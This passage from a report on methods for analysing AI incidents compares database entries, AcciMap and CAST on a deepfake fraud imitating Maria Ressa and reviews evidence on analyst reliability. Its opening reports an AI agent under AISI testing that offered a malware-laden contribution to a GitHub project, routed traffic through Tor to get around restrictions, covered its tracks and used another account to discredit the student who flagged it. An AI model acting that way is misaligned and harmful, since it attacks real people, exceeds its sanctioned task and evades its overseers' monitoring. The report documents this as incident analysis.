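Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the proposal contained a program for installing malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent then tried to cover its tracks and used another account to discredit him. The maintainer refused the code. iTnews' *How a Texas student blew the whistle on a rogue AI hacking* adds that Demir learned only later that he had been arguing with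 an AI agent.

Demir and the maintainer were looking at the same public discussion, so Demir's experience is the best available guide to what the maintainer could see. The discussion showed the code, the accounts and their comments, but there is no sign that it showed that AISI, Anthropic or even an AI was involved. At that point, an analyst would have recorded an attack by the unidentified owner of several GitHub accounts, and a database of AI incidents would have had no reason to include it.

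The maintainer could nonetheless see enough to stop the attack, because he or she needed to know only that the code was malicious to reject it. Similarly, a bank can block a suspicious payment without knowing who made the video that persuaded the customer.

The agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. An investigator who obtained GitHub's connection records might therefore have found only the address of a Tor relay.

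AISI discovered the agent's behaviour through the same use of Tor. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. Staff reviewed the agent's activity, found the malicious proposal and stopped all related tests within an hour of the alert. By then, the unauthorised behaviour had been going on for up to three days.

AISI told GitHub about the attack before publishing its account on 4 August, and the two worked together to notify the users the agent had contacted. The account named neither Demir nor the project. On 20 August, Reuters identified Demir and reported his version of events. Carrier Management (2026), which republished the Reuters article, reports that GitHub had suspended the fake accounts Reuters identified. The public learned the identities of both parties to the attack only because the tester came forward and a journalist found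 the student.

### What the tester could add

AISI's inside knowledge produced explanations that nobody outside could have documented:

- In some runs, an error in the task instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task.
- AISI had allowed open internet access so that agents could download tools, and hadn't expected them to use it against real people.
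- Its monitoring detected unusual traffic but wasn't designed to watch the tests as they ran.
- It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

The last point resembles the gradual drift Rasmussen describes and would belong near the top of an AcciMap. The evidence that the first point was a cause is weaker, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

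Even AISI could not say, in its August report, when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test. The evidence was mixed, so an analyst would have to grade either belief as conjectured, even with the agent's logs.

AISI said in August that its analysis was continuing, and Anthropic announced its own in-depth analysis on 31 August. Both had access to evidence that the maintainer lacked, but each was also assessing its own product or procedures. AISI has said it intends to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, conduct a review.

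Full disclosure didn't prevent mistakes in the databases. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) says that a British government lab developed the AI, although AISI only tested it. The AI Incident Database correctly lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers and AISI among the deployers. However, those fields don't show that nearly all the unauthorised actions, including the attack on the project, came from Anthropic's model.

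### Whether reporting laws reach an unidentified tool maker

A company that must report an incident may have to identify its own product. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems has fields for the product's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A completed form could identify the product's maker, but getting the right company to complete one is difficult.

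Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The EU has moved to postpone most of its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, so Article 73 may have little practical effect before then.

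The EU's code of practice sets out how suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their separate duties. The draft that Ezell and colleagues examined would have signatories report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and analyse its root causes, but it didn't specify how to do that analysis.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition of an incident. An earlier version of the act set much higher thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

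Even the AISI incident would apparently not have met these definitions. The EU definition requires harm, and AISI found none. California's definition covers an incident without harm only if a model deceives its own developer, but Mythos 5 deceived people on GitHub. AISI published its account although neither law required it to.

These laws probably don't cover a face-swapping app, so they offer little help in finding its maker. Even if the maker had a duty to report, a regulator could not enforce that duty against a company it couldn't find.

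An honest tool maker might not know there was anything to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A fraud victim can't alert a tool maker that nobody has identified, so the maker may never hear about the fraud. A large model supplier is slightly more likely to discover the misuse and report it, which could lead regulators to the app built on its model. But the harm would have to be serious enough to report, and the regulator could keep the report confidential.

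Some US states have made technology companies liable for fake intimate images. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws and found that only five explicitly target such companies. The wording of these laws affects what an investigator has to prove. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the provider or developer of technology "that was used to create" an image, so someone must connect the image to the tool. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make such images, so prosecutors could act against the maker of a nudifier app without tracing any particular image to the app. They would still have to identify the maker, but they could start from the app.

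Extending reporting to other firms could produce more leads. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine industries and argues that AI may need several reporting channels because information is likely to be scattered along the supply chain. It gives the example of the US federal database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, where air traffic service employees supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had submitted.

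In a deepfake fraud, a web host, a payment company and an advertising platform could each report the part they had seen. An investigator who combined their reports might identify a tool maker that none of the firms could identify alone. But Wei and Heim warn that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment well, because fear of penalties discourages voluntary reports. A payment company might hesitate to report a suspicious customer if the report could be used as evidence that the company should have closed the account sooner.

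## One deepfake investment advertisement analysed three ways

In early February 2024, a video circulated in the Philippines in which the journalist Maria Ressa seemed to recommend an automated cryptocurrency trading programme. Ressa, who heads the Philippine news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, had never said this. The AI Incident Database lists the fraud as *Incident 919*. Nobody has identified the maker of the AI tool, but Rappler and Qurium, a Swedish digital forensics group, investigated the fraud and published their findings within a month. An analyst can therefore apply each method twice, first to what was public before the investigation and then with the investigators' findings added.

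The analyses below are this reference's own, including the grades and the counts, and no second analyst has checked them.

### What was public before the investigation

The early record consists of two articles. Mail & Guardian's *Nobel peace laureate* (2024), published on 17 February, described the clip, which somebody had made by altering Ressa's interview with the American talk-show host Stephen Colbert. The clip had appeared on Facebook with links to websites imitating Rappler and CNN. Rappler was still trying to find out who had made it and why.

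Most of the detail comes from *Maria Ressa NOT endorsing ‘bitcoin platform’* (2024), a Philippine fact-check that VERA Files published on 28 February. Investors who paid 14,500 pesos would supposedly earn at least 120,000 a month through a platform called Bitcoin Method. The linked website switched between imitations of Rappler and CNN Philippines when a reader reloaded the page. Clicking on the comments opened a form that asked for personal information. The Facebook posts had disappeared by the time of publication, but the website was still online.

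Neither article mentions Microsoft, whose search engine, Bing, had also carried an advertisement for the fake pages. An analyst with technical skills could have learned more by examining the website, as Qurium did.

### What the investigation added

The video came from a new Facebook page called Method Business and had 22,000 views after 21 hours, according to Rappler's *Russian scam network circulates Maria Ressa deepfake through Facebook, Microsoft’s Bing* (2024). The Bing advertisement read "The end for her?" and led to the cloned news pages, which opened only for visitors using Philippine internet providers. Meta removed the video after Rappler reported it, but left the page up. Microsoft took down the Bing advertisement, but within days another appeared that led to the same content at a new address.

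Qurium's *Deep fake of Maria Ressa connected to Russian cyberscam network* reconstructs the preparations from registration records and data left in the files:

- On 28 and 30 November 2023, somebody prepared images for the cloned pages.
- On 10 January 2024, somebody registered the website's address.
- On 11 January, a user of urlscan, a service for examining suspicious websites, flagged it as malicious.
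- On 24 January, somebody created the Facebook page.
- On 25 January, Bing stored a copy of the website, which was then advertising a portable heater.
- On 31 January, somebody uploaded the fake video to Wistia, a video host.
- On 5 February, the last of the cloned pages was ready and the video appeared on Facebook.

Rappler dates the Facebook video to 25 January instead. The later date fits the other evidence better, because Rappler received its first warnings on 6 February and its screenshot was taken 21 hours after the video went up. The date matters for any judgement of Meta, because if the video went up on 25 January, Facebook had been showing it for almost two weeks when people alerted Rappler, rather than about a day.

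No source reports that anyone lost money. The documented harm is to Ressa and the two news organisations, though the fraud also put viewers at risk of financial loss.

### How firmly the evidence ties the named parties to the fraud

Qurium's investigators got their two company names from the heater page. The page included the name of a Russian firm, TD Globus Contract, and code that sent visitors' names and phone numbers to M1, a company that pays websites for customer leads. Qurium found similar code on more than 40 websites linked to TD Globus Contract. People who ordered goods through this network typically paid at the post office and then opened a package containing junk or nothing.

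TD Globus Contract had been inactive in the Russian company register since December 2019, and the registration number on the page was fake. The name may be only a label that fraudsters put on their pages, so it is conjecture that the firm ran the cloned pages.

The evidence about M1 is better but still indirect. According to Qurium, the Bitcoin Method pages also forwarded contact details to M1. However, the published code for this website contains a single product number, and Qurium doesn't specify whether it came from the heater page or the Ressa pages. Paying at a post office also doesn't fit an investment scheme. M1's role as broker of the Ressa campaign is therefore best graded as inferred. A later Qurium investigation, *A journey into the Crypt of cloned media*, found cryptocurrency scams and goods linked to TD Globus Contract on the same server. This makes it more plausible that the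 same people sell both, but it isn't evidence of who placed the Ressa video.

The case for a Russian origin rests partly on Cyrillic text and a Moscow time zone in the metadata of images from the cloned pages. Qurium calls these signs solid but "not conclusive proof", yet says elsewhere in the same report that the video "was made by Russians". Whoever prepared the images in November may not have made the video, since fraudsters can reuse page designs. *Deep fake promotes crypto scam while discrediting Ressa* (Salvosa, 2024), a Philippine news report, repeats the stronger claim but isn't separate evidence for it.

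The motive is also uncertain. Qurium's *A lie told a million times becomes a fact* (2024) presents the video as an attempt to discredit Ressa, whom the previous Philippine government had prosecuted repeatedly. The advertisement fits this account, since it suggested a scandal and didn't mention a product. But a scandal also attracts clicks, and Rappler reports that a fake video of a Filipino businessman circulated in apparently the same way. Qurium's *Tell of Spring* describes another cryptocurrency promotion that imitated a Philippine newspaper and used the politician Raffy Tulfo. Ordinary fraud would explain all of these, so the political motive remains conjecture.

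### The database fields

The AIID has no entry from before the investigation, so the middle column of this table contains a reconstruction based on the current editorial guide. The right-hand column contains the published entry as of July 2026.

| Field | Early record, reconstructed | Published entry |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Deepfake technology developers; synthetic audio generation technology developers | The same |
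| Deployer | Scammers | Russian-linked scam network; TD Globus Contract; M1 Shop |
| Harmed or nearly harmed | Maria Ressa; Rappler; CNN Philippines; Filipino social media users; potential cryptocurrency scam victims; public trust in media institutions | The same |
| Implicated systems | Deepfake technology; synthetic audio generation technology; Facebook | The same two technologies; the Facebook and Microsoft Bing advertising systems |

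The investigation changed who appears as deployer and added Microsoft's advertising system, but left the developer field as vague as before. An earlier version of the AI Incident Database entry listed "Unknown AI voice cloning developers", which editors have since replaced with the label about synthetic audio. The new label avoids the word "unknown" but is less specific. Atherton and McGregor reserve "voice cloning" for cases where a source establishes that somebody imitated a particular voice, and Rappler's article establishes this.

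The entry doesn't show how weak the evidence about TD Globus Contract is. Its only attached source is Rappler's article, which doesn't mention that the company was inactive. A researcher who counts deployers will therefore count an inactive company, or somebody using its name, the same way as an operating one.

Two other details in the entry seem doubtful. It lists Facebook's advertising system, but Rappler describes a video posted on a Facebook page, and the paid advertisement was on Bing. It also dates the incident to 6 February, when people alerted Rappler, but under Atherton and McGregor's rules editors should prefer the date when the deepfake first circulated, which was earlier on either account. One machine-assigned label correctly classes the incident as fraud. Another gives "AI" as the main cause, although people planned and ran the scheme.

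The DISC codebook gives a shorter record. From the early articles, a coder would enter "unknown" for the deployer, the provider and the upstream provider. After the investigation, the coder would change the deployer to "described", because Rappler's article refers to a particular scam network. No article shows M1 or TD Globus Contract using AI to make the video, so a coder who applied Allmendinger and colleagues' rules strictly would omit both, though a more lenient one might include them as part of the network. Meta and Microsoft have no position in the record, because the articles don't show either company's own AI causing the harm.

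DISC also records the type of risk separately from the harm done. The risk here would be fraud, but coders are not allowed to record a harm that the articles describe only as a possibility. They would therefore record reputational harm to Ressa, and a search for incidents with financial losses would miss this one.

### The Actor Map

An Actor Map can include parties that neither made nor used AI. Each role in the table below is there because a source names its holder or somebody must have filled it. For example, somebody must have hosted the cloned pages, although neither investigation names the host.

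| Group | On the early map | Added by the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Government and regulators | Nobody | Nobody |
| Companies supplying services | Meta; maker of the AI tool; host of the cloned pages | Microsoft; Wistia; Cloudflare; Keitaro |
| The fraud operation | Maker of the video; person who posted it on Facebook; operator of the cloned pages; operator of Bitcoin Method | M1; buyer of the Bing advertisement |
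| People and organisations imitated, reached or checking | Ressa; Rappler; CNN Philippines; VERA Files; viewers | The urlscan user |

Cloudflare provided services to the Bitcoin Method website from late January. According to Qurium, Keitaro's traffic-tracking software was "likely" used to restrict the pages to the Philippines. VERA Files is on the map because, as one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, it could have warned Meta.

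The map grew from 12 entries to 19, and the number of named parties from 5 to 11. But the investigation didn't establish who held any of the six roles whose holders were unidentified in the early map. Of the names it added, only TD Globus Contract is linked to one of these roles, as the conjectured operator of the cloned pages. One person may hold several of these roles.

The top row is empty because neither set of sources covers a Philippine law or regulator. An analyst could find out who supervises investment offers in the Philippines without knowing who the fraudsters were, and a fuller analysis would do so. Without that research, writing "weak regulation" in that row would be a guess. The sources also contain almost nothing about the companies' staff or managers, so the usual levels within an organisation are missing.

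### The AcciMap

The outcome to explain is that people in the Philippines risked losing money and personal data to a fake investment. The table grades each factor as documented, inferred or conjectured, on the scale set out earlier.

| Contributing factor | Early grade | Later grade |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody used AI to fake an endorsement by Ressa | Documented | Documented |
| Cloned news pages made the offer look credible | Documented | Documented |
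| A form on the website collected personal details | Documented | Documented |
| The website stayed online after the Facebook posts disappeared | Documented | Documented |
| Nothing stopped the video's maker from imitating Ressa without her consent | Inferred | Inferred |
| Facebook did not remove the video before it had a large audience | Inferred | Documented |
| The AI tool had no consent check | Conjectured | Conjectured |
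| The people behind the campaign wanted to discredit Ressa | Conjectured | Conjectured |
| A newly created Facebook page could spread the video widely | Absent | Documented |
| Microsoft ran an advertisement for the cloned pages | Absent | Documented |
| The pages opened only from the Philippines | Absent | Documented |
| A public warning about the website had no visible effect | Absent | Documented |
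| M1 brokered the campaign | Absent | Inferred |
| Microsoft's reviewers saw a harmless page | Absent | Conjectured |
| Microsoft did not verify who bought the advertisement | Absent | Conjectured |

The investigation confirmed one inferred factor. In February, an analyst could infer from the press coverage that the video had reached many people on Facebook, but could not rule out that the posts had disappeared because their author deleted them. Rappler gave the number of views and established that Meta removed the video after a report.

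The grades for the two factors about the AI tool did not change. Microsoft told Rappler that fraudsters can modify freely available software to remove a watermark, which makes an open model plausible here. But Microsoft was describing such software in general, and nobody tied a particular program to the video. Qurium's investigators studied web addresses, hosting and file data, which led them to companies that sell traffic, but this evidence was unlikely to reveal who made the voice.

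The additional evidence also led to more conjecture. Finding the Bing advertisement raised the question of how Microsoft had approved it, so the share of documented factors rose only from four of eight (50%) to nine of 15 (60%).

Both ends of the arrow into that approval are documented, but the explanation connecting them isn't. Since the pages opened only from the Philippines, a reviewer elsewhere may have seen something harmless and let the advertisement run. But Microsoft may have checked from a Philippine connection and missed the fraud, or never opened the page. The fraudsters may also have changed the page after approval. Bing's stored copy shows that the website was advertising a heater on 25 January, so its owners evidently did change the content.

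An arrow from the urlscan warning is uncertain for a similar reason. The warning came a day after somebody registered the address and almost four weeks before the Ressa campaign, so it may have concerned different content. It still gave anyone who saw it a reason to distrust the website.

Even the arrow from the AI video to the outcome may overstate the video's role. The Bing advertisement promoted the cloned articles, which included a written version of the false interview. A year later, VERA Files' *Trading platform scam on FB misrepresents Sara Duterte, Inquirer.net* (2025) described a Facebook advertisement for another trading platform. The advertisement led to a cloned news page about a made-up law on tax refunds. This suggests that the cloned page may do much of the persuading. If so, a consent check in the video tool might have weakened the Ressa fraud without preventing it.

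### The CAST analysis

For CAST, the hazard is that people see a faked endorsement linked to a fraudulent offer. Three constraints follow from it:

- Nobody should be able to make a realistic video of a living person endorsing an investment without that person's consent.
- Platforms must not show such an endorsement or advertise a page containing one.
- If one gets through, whoever can remove the video, the advertisement or the website must do so before viewers hand over details or money.

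The early record supports a control structure with four controllers: the tool maker, Meta, the host of the cloned pages and VERA Files. The investigation adds Microsoft, Wistia, Cloudflare, Keitaro and M1. The fraudsters remain outside the structure as a disturbance. M1 is hard to place. Qurium describes it as hiding the sellers from scrutiny, which would make it an accomplice, but it counts as a controller here because it could refuse to broker an offer.

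| Controller | Inadequate control | Early grade | Later grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool maker, if it had any control | Nobody enforced the consent constraint | Inferred | Inferred |
| Meta | It did not stop the video before it had a large audience | Inferred | Documented |
| Host of the cloned pages | It left the website online after the Facebook posts disappeared | Documented | Documented |
| Meta | It had too little financial reason to act sooner | Conjectured | Conjectured |
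| Meta | It removed the video but left the page that had posted it | Absent | Documented |
| Microsoft | It ran an advertisement for the cloned pages | Absent | Documented |
| Microsoft | It removed the advertisement, but a near-copy ran days later | Absent | Documented |
| Hosts and platforms | A public warning did not lead to the website's removal | Absent | Documented |
| M1 | It did not check the offer it brokered | Absent | Inferred |
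| Microsoft | Its reviewers had a false picture of the page | Absent | Conjectured |
| Meta and Microsoft | They did not warn each other about what they had removed | Absent | Conjectured |

Most of these also appear on the AcciMap. CAST adds what happened after a platform acted, because the analyst has to ask whether each control action stopped too soon. In this case, Meta decided to leave the page up, and the Bing advertisement returned. Both are easy to overlook on the AcciMap because they came after most of the events that led to the outcome.

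CAST also requires the analyst to establish who was responsible for each control. Meta had banned deepfakes in 2020, as Qurium points out, so it had already accepted some responsibility. Meta told Rappler that it had removed the video under its policy against fraud and deception. In a separate public statement, it described plans to label AI images that carry standard markers, which depend on tool makers to add them. If an unidentified maker adds no markers, or a user removes them, Meta's reviewers lose one source of information about the content.

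Microsoft told Rappler that it had closed 520,000 accounts for fraudulent or misleading activity since April 2023, using automated and manual methods. The company had controls, but the figure doesn't explain why they failed here.

Later reporting by Horwitz and Tham of Reuters describes internal documents in which Meta weighed the cost of stricter enforcement against government penalties. In one from 2025, Meta worried that a sudden fall in revenue from scam advertisements could upset its business projections. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found 63 scam advertisers that had spent $49 million on political advertisements on Meta's platforms. Daily Tribune (2025) reported that the Philippine campaign group Scam Watch Pilipinas called Meta's checks on advertisers largely automated and easy to get around.

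This is substantial evidence about paid advertising on Facebook, but the Ressa video was apparently an ordinary post, for which Meta received no advertising fee. Most of the new evidence is also from 2025. It therefore does not change the grade of the conjecture that money delayed Meta's response to this video.

The questions left at the end of the CAST analysis are more useful after the investigation, because most of them now have somebody who could answer:

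- What did Microsoft's reviewers see when they checked the page, and from which country did they check it?
- Who paid for the Bing advertisement, and what proof of identity did Microsoft require?
- Had anyone reported the Facebook video before Rappler did?
- Whose account uploaded the video to Wistia?
- What happened to people who filled in the form?
- Which program generated the voice, and did it have a consent check?

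Microsoft, Meta and Wistia may hold answers to the first four questions. Qurium's *Scam Empire* suggests where to look for the fifth, since it describes investment frauds in which affiliate marketers find victims for call centres and the proceeds go through fake companies. An investigator would probably have to reach the video's maker to answer the last one.

### Recommendations and the three results compared

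A recommendation stays on the list only if it would probably have helped whichever AI tool the fraudsters used. The early record supports two, and both AcciMap and CAST produce them:

- Meta should check videos of public figures recommending investments before they spread widely.
- When Meta removes a fraudulent post, it should report the linked website to its host.

With the investigation's evidence, both methods produce two more recommendations for Microsoft. It should open advertised pages from the country where the advertisement will appear, before approval and again while the advertisement runs, and it should check new web addresses against public warnings. Only the AcciMap produces a recommendation to limit how far new Facebook pages can spread investment offers. Only CAST produces recommendations that Meta suspend the page as well as the post, and that Microsoft compare new advertisements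 with those it has removed.

Consent checks in AI tools go on the set-aside list because they would do nothing if the fraudsters ran an open model. Advertiser verification also goes on the list because Microsoft may have verified the advertiser and been given a stolen identity. Warnings between Meta and Microsoft go there too, since the two companies may already have exchanged them.

| Result, early → later | AIID entry | DISC coding | Actor Map and AcciMap | CAST |
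|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties found | 9 → 11 labels, including 3 → 5 names | 1 → 2 | 12 → 19, including 5 → 11 names | 4 → 9 controllers |
| Factors found | None, only a risk label | None, only a risk label | 8 → 15 | 4 → 11 |
| Share of factors documented | Not applicable | Not applicable | 50% → 60% | 25% → 55% |
| Recommendations kept | None | None | 2 → 5 | 2 → 6 |
| Who could act on them | Not recorded | Not recorded | Meta and website hosts → also Microsoft | Meta and website hosts → also Microsoft |
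| Tool maker identified | No | No | No | No |

The factor counts depend on how finely an analyst divides the factors. Merging the AcciMap's three entries about Microsoft's advertisement into one would leave 13 factors, nine of them (69%) documented. The same analyst also produced both systemic analyses from the same sources, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one.

Hindsight probably helped both. Someone who already knows about the replacement advertisement is more likely to notice in the early record that the website had stayed online, and may give that fact more weight than it would have received in February 2024. Evidence that wasn't yet public may therefore have influenced the recommendation to report websites to their hosts. A fairer test would be to give the early articles to analysts who had never heard of the case, and record their findings before showing them the investigation.

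The choice of incident also helped, because Rappler had a forensic group to assist it and an unusual reason to investigate, since the fraud used its own chief executive. Most victims of deepfake fraud have neither. Applying CAST to the early record alone identified four inadequate controls, only one of them documented, which is closer to what an analyst could expect from a typical entry in the database.

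The comparison also favours AcciMap and CAST because it judges them on a task the databases aren't meant for. The AIID's fields weren't designed to produce recommendations, and neither systemic analysis would help a researcher find every fraud that mentions M1. One case can show that an analyst can derive specific advice for platforms while the tool maker is unidentified, but not how often this works or whether the advice would reduce fraud.

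All the recommendations are for companies that the investigators could observe from outside. Meta and Microsoft have the most entries partly because their actions left public traces, and the tool maker has the fewest because it left none. An investigator who identified the tool might find that a simple change to it would have done more than any measure on either list.

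## Whether analysts agree and whether their findings are right

One analyst produced both systemic analyses of the Ressa fraud. Someone else with the same articles might have drawn different arrows, and both analysts could have been wrong about why the fraud got as far as it did. Safety researchers test reliability and validity separately. A method is reliable if different analysts get the same result, or if one analyst gets the same result twice. It is valid if the result is correct, which in practice means that it matches a trusted standard.

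Analysts can agree and still be wrong. Two people who read the false reports in 2018 that the road in Tempe was unlit would probably both have put poor lighting on their AcciMaps.

Validity is harder to test than reliability because nobody has a complete list of an accident's causes. Deciding what counts as a cause and where to stop looking takes judgement, as with the arrows on an AcciMap. Researchers therefore usually compare an analyst's findings with those of experts, so an analyst who finds a real cause the experts overlooked is scored lower for it.

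### AcciMap in the hands of practitioners

For a doctoral thesis, Branford had several people analyse the same accident independently, using AcciMap guidelines written for the purpose. Each participant's results differed from everyone else's and from those of AcciMap experts. Some differences were trivial, and better instructions could have removed others. But several were important and arguably unavoidable, because parts of the analysis depend on judgement.

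A fixed list of categories might leave less to judgement. Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*, tested one for accidents on organised outdoor activities. The scheme has 14 broad codes, divided into 107 specific ones. Eleven people who worked in the field used it to code factors from four incident reports on two occasions.

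| Average agreement | Broad codes | Specific codes |
|---|---|---|
| One person's two attempts | 83.6% | 74% |
| Different people, first attempt | 68.8% | 58.5% |
| Different people, second attempt | 73.9% | 64.1% |
| Match with the scheme's creators, first attempt | 73.9% | 67.6% |
| Match with the scheme's creators, second attempt | 75.3% | 70.8% |

Researchers in this field usually want agreement of at least 70% to 80%. Goode and colleagues concluded that the scheme was not yet reliable or valid enough. Agreement was lowest on the specific codes, which would be the most useful for preventing accidents. "Valid" here means only that people used the codes as their creators would have. Participants received a list of factors, so the test couldn't establish whether they would have found those factors themselves.

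*Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice* (Salmon, King and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test with 67 healthcare practitioners in Queensland, Australia. The researchers trained them to use AcciMap on an error in giving a patient medication, then compared their diagrams with an expert analysis. The practitioners were good at placing factors at the right level of the healthcare system but only moderately good at identifying the links between them.

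King, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the use of systems thinking methods in healthcare*, followed 67 Australian healthcare workers for six months after training them in the same methods. The workers rated AcciMap relatively highly overall, on criteria that included validity, ease of use and uptake by employers. Lack of time was the most common obstacle. The two papers share several authors and may describe the same 67 people, so they shouldn't count as two independent results.

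The participants in *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare* (Igene, Johnson and Long, 2021) had to find the factors themselves. Fifteen NHS staff in Scotland, experienced in analysing incidents but new to AcciMap, worked in three teams of five. They had two hours and only a timeline of events to analyse the case of an American hospital patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for somebody else. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links, according to a summary in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023). They agreed more about what staff had done than about the organisational factors behind it. In an AI fraud, there is usually least evidence about the organisations, so analysts would probably agree even less.

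### Thirty analysts and the Uber crash

When Stanton compared eight methods on the Uber crash, he had no reliability figures for CAST. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* later provided some, using the same crash. Thirty safety practitioners and researchers applied AcciMap, CAST and the newer AcciNet, and did so again four weeks later. After training and a practice case, they had an hour for each analysis. Most had little experience with the methods, and only two rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high.

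For AcciMap, the analysts sorted 37 listed factors into eight levels and drew links between them. For CAST, they matched 17 listed factors to 14 control and feedback mechanisms on a finished control structure, then classified each failure.

To score two analyses, the researchers treated one as a prediction of the other. A link in both is a hit (H), a link in only the first is a false alarm (FA), a link in only the second is a miss (M), and a possible link in neither is a correct rejection (CR). The hit rate is H / (H + M). A correlation called the Matthews coefficient combines all four counts:

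MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

Suppose there are 100 possible links and two analysts draw 20 each, with eight in common. They agree on 76 of the 100, but 68 of those are links that neither drew. The hit rate is 8/20, or 0.4, and the coefficient is (8 × 68 − 12 × 12) / 1,600 = 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

The table gives the hit rates from the study, whose authors regarded anything above 0.8 as acceptable.

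| Task | One analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: place factors at levels | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| AcciMap: link factors | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| CAST: match factors to controls | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| CAST: classify failures | 0.43 | 0.56 |

An analyst typically drew only about a quarter of the links that another analyst drew, and barely a third of those the same analyst drew a month later. This is a serious weakness for AcciMap, because the links turn a list of factors into an explanation.

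Across both tasks, the agreement coefficient between different analysts was 0.49 for CAST and 0.31 for AcciMap. When analysts repeated their own work, the coefficients were similar, at 0.47 for CAST and 0.49 for AcciMap. The comparison between analysts used only ten of the more experienced participants, in their second session, which may explain why different people classified CAST failures more consistently than the same person did over time.

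CAST's advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because its users had fewer factors to place and didn't have to draw links. They were also given a control structure, and the researchers say that reliability would have been lower if participants had built their own. Someone investigating a fraud with an unidentified tool maker would have to build one.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) had earlier tested the validity of the three methods in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* by comparing participants' analyses with an expert analysis. All three methods had similar, moderate scores, which the researchers considered unsatisfactory.

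The reliability study followed the same procedure. Its only NTSB source on the crash is the preliminary report, although the final report had come out about a year before the workshops. If the expert analysis was also based on the preliminary report, participants could have matched it perfectly without learning that Uber's software delayed braking by one second.

### Four analyses of one ferry disaster

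Published analyses are a better guide to how much analysts agree when they have to find the factors themselves. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The two STAMP analyses shared 65% of their causal factors, and the two AcciMap analyses shared 38%. The overlap between a STAMP analysis and an AcciMap analysis was as low as 8%.

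Low overlap between two methods doesn't show which one was wrong, and both could have found real causes of different kinds. Filho and colleagues nevertheless call this overlap a measure of validity. With only two analyses per method, the gap between 65% and 38% may also be due more to who did the analyses than to the methods. An earlier version of the comparison, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (2017), used the same four analyses but reported overlaps of 61% and 31%. Even deciding whether two analysts have named the same factor takes some judgement.

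Other evidence on CAST and STAMP is limited. Underwood, Waterson and Braithwaite (2016), in *'Accident investigation in the wild'*, asked six people to apply STAMP to data from a realistic simulated investigation. This is closer to real work than using a prepared list, but the test was too small to measure agreement. In a comparison of investigation methods published by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, a participant reported that CAST had left "several dozen questions" about why the accident occurred.

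None of these studies measured whether two CAST analysts ask the same questions, so the method's reliability is unknown for a fraud whose analysis consists mostly of questions.

### How a method affects what its user finds

The low overlap between methods is not surprising. *What is Your Accident Model?*, a chapter from a guide for investigators, explains that where people look for causes depends on how they believe accidents happen. Someone who pictures a row of falling dominoes looks for the event just before the last one, while someone who believes that accidents result from hidden weaknesses looks at management decisions.

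The rows of an AcciMap explicitly show analysts where to look for causes. Stanton (2022), in *Road Collision Investigation Project*, regards this as an advantage, because causes far from the road are easy to overlook. Investigators working with English police forces used Actor Maps and AcciMaps on 37 collisions and recorded 1,656 factors, about 45 per collision. About 60% of the factors concerned things such as legislation, standards, budgets and public information. The factors were much the same across types of collision.

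British roads may really have a few widespread weaknesses that contribute to most collisions, or the investigators, who had all trained on the same eight-level template, may have found what it prompted them to look for. Somebody would have to give the same case files to people using a different method to tell which explanation is right. Stanton acknowledges that a factor's influence is much harder to prove near the top of the diagram than at the roadside.

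Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity theory in accident causation*, used AcciMap to search 11 catastrophes for 15 "systems thinking tenets", conditions that researchers believe contribute to accidents. They concluded that the tenets can play a role, but the exercise also led them to question AcciMap's capability. Finding these conditions in known disasters is weak evidence that they cause accidents, since many organisations that have had no disaster may share them.

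Missing evidence makes this problem worse because wrong guesses are harder to disprove. In Tempe, an analyst who suspected weak regulation could check that against the NTSB's findings on Arizona. In the Ressa fraud, an analyst who sees the empty government row as unfinished work will be tempted to fill it with "weak regulation", but the record contains nothing to check that against.

A second analyst may give in to the same temptation, making the two appear more reliable. Better lists of categories could also make analysts appear more reliable. Igene (2021), in *Development and assessment of the reliability and validity*, argues that combining AcciMap with categories designed for healthcare IT would improve both reliability and validity. It may do so when analysts have good evidence to sort, but when they have little, a category such as "poor oversight" gives them all the same guess to make.

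CAST has its own bias, because analysts who start by looking at control will describe every cause as a missing or inadequate control. But they can at least write "Which regulator was responsible for this?" and leave the question unanswered.

### Agreement that a party is unknown

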